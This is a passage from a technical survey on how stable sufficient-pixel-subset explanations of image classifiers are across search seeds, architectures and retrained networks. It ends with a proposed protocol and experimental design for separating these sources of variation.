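*What Pixels Are Enough?* directly tests how much the random seed changes the masks found by SEAMS, the soft-mask method with a learnable budget. It compares five runs per image after thresholding each mask at 0.5. When the masks preserved the class probability, their average intersection over union was 0.62 on a small vision transformer and 0.60 on a small ConvNeXt, both equivalent to a Dice coefficient of about 0.76. The transformer's masks covered about 1.7% of the image on average, so chance would give a Dice coefficient of about 0.017.

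The runs found the same area, but not exactly the same pixels. If two masks are the same size, a Dice coefficient of 0.76 means that about a quarter of the pixels in each are missing from the other. For a mask covering 1.7% of a 224×224 image, that is about 200 of 850 pixels.

The abstract describes the masks as stable across random initialisations, but according to the appendix, every run starts from the same uniform mask. The seeds change only the random distortions and blurs applied during optimisation. The study therefore measures sampling noise and doesn't test whether a different starting mask would lead to a different object. The starting mask could matter much more than the distortions in a picture of a basket of strawberries, where SEAMS typically keeps only one or a few of the berries.

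ReX's results vary between runs mainly because it cuts the image at random positions. The first cuts determine which masked images the search can test, so Chockler and colleagues average over 20 partitions in each run. Another run draws 20 different partitions, so the pixel ranking still changes slightly.

Averaging also affects which of several correct answers ReX returns. In the bus photograph, the peak around the rear tyre came to dominate as the number of partitions grew. With enough partitions, nearly every run would extract its subset from that peak, and the runs would agree closely even though the image has a second explanation. Agreement between runs therefore isn't evidence that an explanation is unique.

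The standard deviations published with ReX's benchmark results describe how subset size varies from image to image, not how much it varies when the search is repeated on the same image. That is why even Grad-CAM, which involves no randomness, has a large one.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) extracted ReX subsets for 1,000 images and 15 networks and compared them by Dice coefficient and Hausdorff distance. They used the same random seed throughout, so every search of an image began with the same cuts. This removes one source of variation between networks, but the comparison does not measure how far a subset would move if only the seed changed.

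A single ReX run is enough for a rough estimate of how much the answer varies between runs. One can average the first ten partitions and the last ten separately, then extract a subset of pixels from each half and compare the two. These subsets will probably differ more than subsets from two full runs would, since each uses half as many partitions.

### Combining the runs

Repeated runs can show which pixels are reliably part of the answer. In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2025) run a randomised explainer ten times and classify each pixel as important or unimportant on every run. Their method explains a network's internal representation of an image instead of its label, but the same idea applies to subsets of pixels. They argue that the spread of a pixel's scores can be a misleading measure of how certain its importance is. If the cut-off for importance is 2, a pixel that scores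 5.6 ± 1.2 is as certainly important as one that scores 5.6 ± 0.1.

If a pixel is important in a share $p$ of the runs, its uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. REPEAT's published formula instead weights each run by the pixel's score relative to the highest score on the map. A pixel that passes the cut-off in every run with half the highest score therefore gets a $p$ of 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty. The weighting matters little if all the scores are close together, as in the paper's example. For subsets, the unweighted share of runs is simpler and avoids this problem.

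Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often the search selects a given pixel. A pixel with a 74% chance of being selected in each run still has about a 1 in 20 chance of being selected in all ten.

The shares also can't distinguish noise from several correct answers. If half of the runs return one bicycle and half return the other, every wheel has the maximum uncertainty, although every run is correct. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at which pixels appear together in the same run.

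Combining the runs into one answer is even riskier. Suppose five runs rank the wheels A, B, C, D and five rank them C, D, A, B, where A and B belong to one bicycle and C and D to the other. If each wheel gets four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth, A and C each total 30 points, while B and D each total 20. The combined top two are one wheel from each bicycle, which isn't enough to produce the label, although the top two from every individual run were.

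Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, tested several ways of combining ten explanation methods. They masked the 20 top-ranked patches of each image and measured how well the classifier still performed, so a lower score means a better ranking. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, combining the methods gave worse rankings than using the best single method, which scored 0.34. Plain averaging scored 0.37, and four voting schemes scored between 0.35 and 0.39.

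The voting schemes improved to between 0.30 and 0.32 after Xu and colleagues kept only the top explanations whose disagreements fitted a particular noise model. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the noise model rather than from leaving out weaker methods. On their second measure, consistency, the best single method still beat all four filtered votes.

The noise model assumes that there is one true ranking and that each explanation is a distorted copy of it. This is reasonable for repeated runs on an image with one explanation, but wrong for an image of two bicycles, which has more than one. When the aim is a sufficient subset, it is safer to keep the runs separate and choose among subsets that have already passed the sufficiency test.

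### A protocol for repeated runs

The following procedure works with any randomised search:

1. Keep the classifier, the masking value, the units, the test and the settings fixed. Run the same seed twice to check that the results match. If they don't, something other than the seed is adding noise, such as rounding differences on the GPU.
2. Run the search with ten different seeds.
3. Trim every subset until it is 1-minimal, always trying the lowest-ranked pixels first. Then classify each final masked image once more on its own.
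4. Record the smallest, median and largest subset sizes.
5. Calculate the Dice coefficient for each of the 45 pairs of runs, and compare it with $2pq/(p+q)$. Look at all the values, because an average can hide separate groups.
6. Where two subsets barely overlap, confirm that each is sufficient. Both may be right.

Running the search with ten different seeds will usually reveal an alternative that it finds often. If 30% of runs return the alternative, the chance that all ten miss it is 3%. If only 10% return it, that chance is 35%, and it takes 29 runs to reduce it to 5%. The masking test described above can reveal an alternative with a single call, however rarely the search returns it.

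Suppose ten ReX runs on a 224×224 photograph of two beagles give these results after trimming:

| Location of the subset | Runs | Size in pixels | Average Dice within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face of the left dog | 7 | 900 to 1,100 | 0.70 |
| Face of the right dog | 3 | 1,200 to 1,300 | 0.66 |

The subsets each cover about 2% of the image, so two random subsets of that size would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.02. The subsets fall into two groups, and no subset from one group overlaps any from the other. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.37, but no pair has a value near that, so the average should not be read as a sign of one answer with a lot of noise.

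All ten subsets pass the test when they are the classifier's only input, so the difference between the dogs is not an error. One run found a sufficient subset of 900 pixels, so the minimum is at most 900 and the largest subset is at least 1.4 times the minimum size.

The differences within a group also need checking, by running the classifier on only the pixels that two subsets share. Two 1,000-pixel subsets with a Dice coefficient of 0.70 share 700 pixels. If those 700 pixels alone preserve the label, each subset contained 300 unnecessary pixels that trimming one pixel at a time failed to reveal. If they don't, preserving the label probably requires additional pixels, but different sets of them can work.

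Each run makes about 3,000 model calls, including trimming, so ten runs take half a minute at 1,000 calls a second. A user who finds this result can report the 900-pixel subset together with the smallest one from the right dog. The seven-to-three split shows how often the search ended on each dog. That depends on the random cuts and the sizes and positions of the dogs as well as on the classifier, so the split doesn't show that the classifier prefers the left dog.

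If the sizes range from 400 to 2,900 pixels and most pairs overlap little more than chance would predict, the search is performing poorly on some seeds, because the largest subset is at least seven times the minimum size. Using four times as many partitions should halve the noise in the ranking. If the large subsets then shrink towards 400 pixels, noise was the main problem. If the subsets are already similar in size and still overlap little after the increase, the image probably has many interchangeable explanations, as the all-green image does. Repeating the search over superpixels can then show whether the subsets come from the same part of the picture.

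## How much the answer changes from one model to another

Two classifiers can give a photograph the same label based on different pixels, so a subset that is sufficient for one may not be sufficient for the other. This matters to anyone who replaces a model or studies a public network in place of a proprietary one. The difference between two models is hard to measure because the search returns somewhat different pixels each time it runs, even on the same model, so part of any measured difference is noise.

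### Fifteen networks on the same photographs

Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on three networks from each of five families. Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs, and ConvNeXt is a ResNet updated with ideas from transformers. ViT and EVA are transformers, and the largest EVA network has about a billion parameters. The table covers the half of the 1,000 photographs that came from ImageNet's validation set, which has known labels.

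| Family | Average subset, share of image | When the label is right | When it is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88–89% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87–90% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80–84% |

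Subset sizes differed between families by more than chance would plausibly explain (p < 0.001) in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the sizes together and compares the families' ranks. A Friedman test, which ranks the networks separately on each image, also found differences within every family except Inception. The families differed again on 50 images from another collection, Caltech-256.

The 15 networks differ in these tests, but architecture may not be the reason, because they also differ in pretraining data, number of parameters and input size. The families also rank differently in the ReX benchmark described earlier, where subsets averaged 3% of the image on ResNet50 and 17% on a ViT. In these tests, the three ResNet-152 networks need more of the image than two of the three ViTs.

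All 15 networks had larger subsets for wrong labels than for right ones. A regression that allowed for differences between the networks put the gap at 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. The estimate for Caltech-256 was 3.3 points. Its printed standard error of 0.01% is probably a misprint, because the accuracies imply only 37 mistakes across all the networks. In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for right labels than for wrong ones. Their test required a fixed high confidence instead of the top label, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the test.

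Kelly and colleagues suggest using subset size as a warning sign of a wrong label. For EVA Giant, the average subset size is 5.2% for right labels and 6.5% for wrong ones. Sizes probably vary between images by much more than this difference, so I expect such a check to miss most mistakes.

### How much the subsets overlap

The next comparison used the most accurate network from each family, on images that all five labelled correctly. The table lists some of the Dice coefficients with two reference values that I calculated from the average subset sizes: the overlap of two random subsets, and the overlap if the smaller subset lay entirely inside the larger.

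| Pair | Measured Dice | Chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt and ViT | 0.304 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| EVA and ConvNeXt | 0.287 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| ResNet and Inception | 0.282 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| EVA and ViT | 0.253 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| EVA and ResNet | 0.165 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| EVA and Inception | 0.141 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

All ten pairs overlap more than chance predicts, by a factor of 1.7 to 5. ResNet and Inception overlap almost as much as EVA and ConvNeXt, but chance accounts for more of their overlap. The overlap between EVA and Inception is weak evidence of agreement, because the study measured a Dice coefficient of 0.14, the value expected if both subsets fell at random within the same 60% of the picture.

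Differences in size also affect the Hausdorff distance. It averaged 139 pixels between Inception and EVA, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that Inception's subsets lie in different places. But two squares with the same centre on a 224×224 image, one covering 23% of it and the other 5%, have a Hausdorff distance of about 40 pixels. If they share a corner instead, the distance is about 80, although the small square still lies inside the large one. Part of the 139 pixels therefore reflects the size of Inception's subsets.

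### Search noise and multiple answers

In a photograph of a seashell, ResNet-152's subset lay far from the other networks' subsets. Because every search began with the same cuts, Kelly and colleagues attribute this difference to the network. But a shared seed doesn't remove the noise, because a tiny difference in two networks' scores can change which rectangles ReX refines, and the searches then diverge.

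The Dice coefficient of 0.287 between EVA and ConvNeXt is hard to interpret because there is no comparison between runs on one network with different seeds. It would be a large drop if such runs had a coefficient of 0.7, but if they had 0.3, the two networks might not differ at all.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* does make this comparison for its soft masks. Masks for a small vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt had an average intersection over union of 0.13, equivalent to a Dice coefficient of 0.23, against 0.76 for repeated runs on either network. The paper concludes that the networks select different evidence and that optimisation noise doesn't explain the gap. The shared starting mask probably inflates the agreement between repeated runs, but I doubt that it accounts for so wide a gap. The two networks' masks still overlap far more than they would by chance, which would give a Dice coefficient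 of about 0.014.

A low overlap can also arise when an image has several sufficient subsets. Suppose two networks both return the label when given any one of four parts of an object, and the search on each network ends on one of those parts at random. The two searches end on the same part a quarter of the time. If the subsets have a Dice coefficient of 0.7 when the parts match and 0 when they don't, the average is 0.18. That is within the range Kelly and colleagues measured between families, even though the two networks respond to exactly the same evidence.

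Two models can also assign different labels when their subsets overlap heavily. For a photograph of a home theatre, EVA and a ConvNeXt had very similar subsets, but EVA classified the image as "home theater" and the ConvNeXt classified it as "television".

A more direct test is to run one network on the other's subset and check whether it outputs the same label. This takes one model call, and it gives the right answer in the example with four parts, where the overlap is misleading.

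### Resolution and masking value

Kelly and colleagues report subset size as a share of the image because the networks take inputs of different sizes, but the searches still aren't equivalent. ReX's default step of ten pixels is 0.02% of a 224×224 image but 0.004% of a 512×512 one, so the search can trim more finely on a network with a larger input. The same share of a larger input also shows more detail.

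The masking value probably matters more. ReX masked with zeros, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that networks with large subsets may simply perform poorly on such images, and that another value might affect other networks more.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) give evidence for this in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They ran the SAG search on 5,000 ImageNet images, with its usual 7×7 grid and 90% confidence threshold. For four networks, they used both a blurred and a plain grey filling. Swin-T is a transformer, and LeViT is a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, a technique called *distillation*.

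| Network | Patches per subset, blur | Patches per subset, grey | Partial subsets, blur | Partial subsets, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT | 5.5 | 6.3 | 254 | 235 |

Swin-T needs more patches than ResNet50 when the filling is blur, but fewer when it is grey. If only one filling had been tested, the resulting order would therefore have looked like a fact about the two architectures.

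### Gradual and sudden loss of confidence

The last two columns of the table show what happens when a sufficient subset loses some of its patches. Jiang and colleagues removed patches one at a time and counted the combinations that still gave the network at least half the original confidence. A high count means confidence falls gradually, which they call *compositional* behaviour. They call a network *disjunctive* if any of several small sets of patches is enough to make it confident.

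Ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt came out as compositional, while older convolutional networks and distilled transformers came out as much less so. The size of the contrast depends heavily on whether the filling is blur or grey. Swin-T has 24 times as many partial subsets as ResNet50 with blur, but six times as many with grey. A few images with large subsets may also dominate the averages, because a subset of eight patches contains about 250 smaller combinations and one of 15 contains over 32,000.

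To isolate the effect of one component, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of ConvNeXt and Swin that differed only in *normalisation*, the step that rescales a network's internal values. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number of partial subsets by 78% in both designs, from 3,090 to 673 and from 4,276 to 943, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Across three ordinary Swin-T networks trained from different seeds, the number of partial subsets had a standard deviation of about 490, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

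In ConvNeXt, the same switch barely changed the subset size, from 6.6 patches to 6.5. Two networks can therefore have equally small subsets and still respond very differently when part of the subset is removed.

### Whether tiny subsets mean overfitting

Kelly and colleagues think the very small subsets for ConvNeXt and EVA may indicate *overfitting*, where networks learn peculiarities of their training images that don't carry over to new ones. They also find that larger models tend to have smaller subsets, except among the ViTs, where both Huge versions have larger subsets than the Large one.

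However, the networks with smaller average subsets are generally more accurate on the validation images, which were held back from training. Across the 15 networks, the rank correlation between average subset size and accuracy is about −0.8. The networks come from only five families, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A larger set of results comes from Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* They count how many non-overlapping sufficient subsets, or "views", an image has. Their search works as follows:

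1. Split the visible area into 16 superpixels and mask the one whose removal changes the score least.
2. Split the remaining area again and repeat, until the next removal would change the label. What is left is one view.
3. Mask that view, restore everything else and search again. Stop when the unused pixels no longer produce the label.

Kawano and colleagues state that removing any superpixel from a finished view changes the label. The search doesn't guarantee this, because it checks the label only after removing the superpixel that changes the score least. With more than two classes, removing a different one might keep the label. The views are still sufficient and don't overlap, so their number is a valid lower bound.

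On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ResNet-101 correctly classified 54% of the images with one view, 81% of those with two and 94% of those with ten or more. Networks that averaged more views on 1,000 images also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93, even though the search never uses the true labels. On distorted versions of ImageNet, the correlation was 0.92.

Small subsets and many views go together because more subsets fit in an image without overlap when each is smaller. At most four fit if each covers 25% of the image, and at most 20 if each covers 5%. A network with tiny subsets may therefore have a lot of spare evidence, which would let it recognise an object even when part of it is hidden.

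Training methods could produce the same correlations. Jiang and colleagues compared an older ResNet50 with three others that had the same basic design but were trained on more heavily altered images (data augmentation). Accuracy rose from 76% to 80%, the average subset shrank from 7.3 patches to about six, and the number of subsets per image rose from 6.8 to between 9.5 and 11. Augmentation normally reduces overfitting, yet here it made the subsets smaller. It may also make a network more tolerant of masks, which would shrink the subsets even if the network had learned nothing more about the objects.

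The networks may still rely on backgrounds, which can improve accuracy on the validation images too. Whether the pixels show the background is better evidence of this than how many pixels there are.

### Training the same network again

Most comparisons of architectures use one trained copy of each network. We need to know how much two copies of the same network differ when only the training seed changes before we can attribute a difference to the architecture.

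Subset size seems fairly stable when the same design is retrained. Jiang and colleagues trained five designs three times each. Across the three copies, the average number of patches had a standard deviation of 0.07 for Swin-T, 0.13 for a ResNet50 and 0.16 for LeViT. It was 0.74 for DeiT-S, another transformer, so a single copy of that network would be a poor basis for comparison.

The pixels themselves seem much less stable. In the overinterpretation study, a second ResNet18 trained from a different start recognised only 26% of the first one's pixel subsets, no better than networks of other designs. Jiang and colleagues did not report the overlap between retrained copies, but in a closely related experiment they measured the insertion AUC of one network's saliency map on another network, scaled so that 0 corresponds to a fully blurred image and 1 to the original.

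| Network | Its own maps | Exchanged with a near twin | Exchanged with ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Swin-T | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The near twins are separately trained versions with smaller filters or smaller attention windows. "Exchanged" is the average result when each network is tested on the other's map. Most of the loss comes from using another trained network's map at all, and moving to a different architecture adds little. Networks of the same type do lie closer together overall in the plots, as Jiang and colleagues emphasise, but these examples suggest that type accounts for a small part of the difference. Part of the loss may also come from each map being optimised for one network.

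Explanations that rely on a network's internal values can also vary with the training seed. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studied *patch decoding*, which applies a vision transformer's final classification layer to each patch token to map where the class appears. With the same architecture and synthetic data, some seeds gave maps that highlighted the object and others gave maps that highlighted the background. Schaffer and colleagues also constructed a toy transformer whose weights can be set to give either kind of map without changing any of its outputs. Black-box methods have an advantage here, because a subset search that uses only inputs and outputs would return the same answer for every version of the toy model.

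### A design that separates the sources of variation

For subset size, the problem can be written as a sum of effects. Let $y_{ikr}$ be the logarithm of the subset size for image $i$, network $k$ and search run $r$:

$$y_{ikr} = \mu + a_i + b_{f(k)} + c_k + d_{ik} + e_{ikr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the image, $b_{f(k)}$ is the effect of the network's architecture, and $c_k$ is the effect of the particular trained copy. The term $d_{ik}$ covers a network's response to a particular image, and $e_{ikr}$ is search noise. Separating $d_{ik}$ from $e_{ikr}$ requires repeated runs on the same image and network, and separating $b_{f(k)}$ from $c_k$ requires more than one trained copy of the same architecture.

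A workable experiment would be to train three architectures from three seeds each, on the same data with the same augmentation and input size, and then search 200 images that all nine networks label correctly, using five search seeds for each image on each network. At 3,000 model calls per search, that makes 27 million calls, or seven and a half hours at 1,000 calls a second. Training would take far longer, unless the dataset were small, such as CIFAR-10.

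Each image then has 45 subsets, which form 990 pairs, and these pairs fall into three groups. Pairs from different photographs add a baseline that shows how much subsets overlap just because objects tend to be near the centre. The Dice coefficients below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Pair of subsets | Pairs per image | Average Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, different search seeds | 90 | 0.70 |
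| Same architecture, different training seeds | 225 | 0.35 |
| Different architectures | 675 | 0.30 |
| Different photographs | – | 0.05 |

The 990 pairs share networks and images, so they are not independent measurements. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole images. Three copies per architecture give only a rough estimate of the effect of retraining.

Two more tests would address the remaining confounds. Repeating the searches with a second masking value would show whether the order of the architectures depends on the value used. Showing each subset to the other eight networks would show whether the networks really disagree or the searches just found different subsets among several that work. This second test would take only 72,000 more calls. It should also include a random subset of the same size from the same object, because some networks tolerate masks better than others.

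When the images are aligned, as brain scans usually are, one can also average saliency over images before comparing networks. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank fixed regions by their saliency in each image, take each region's median rank over the dataset and correlate these ranks between separately trained networks. They report correlations that are stable across seeds. This method would work poorly on ImageNet, where the object can be anywhere in the image.

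With the invented figures, search noise lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.70, and retraining lowers it further to 0.35. Changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.05 more, to 0.30. An experiment with one copy of each network and one search seed would have measured only the final 0.30, and researchers could easily have attributed the whole disagreement to architecture.
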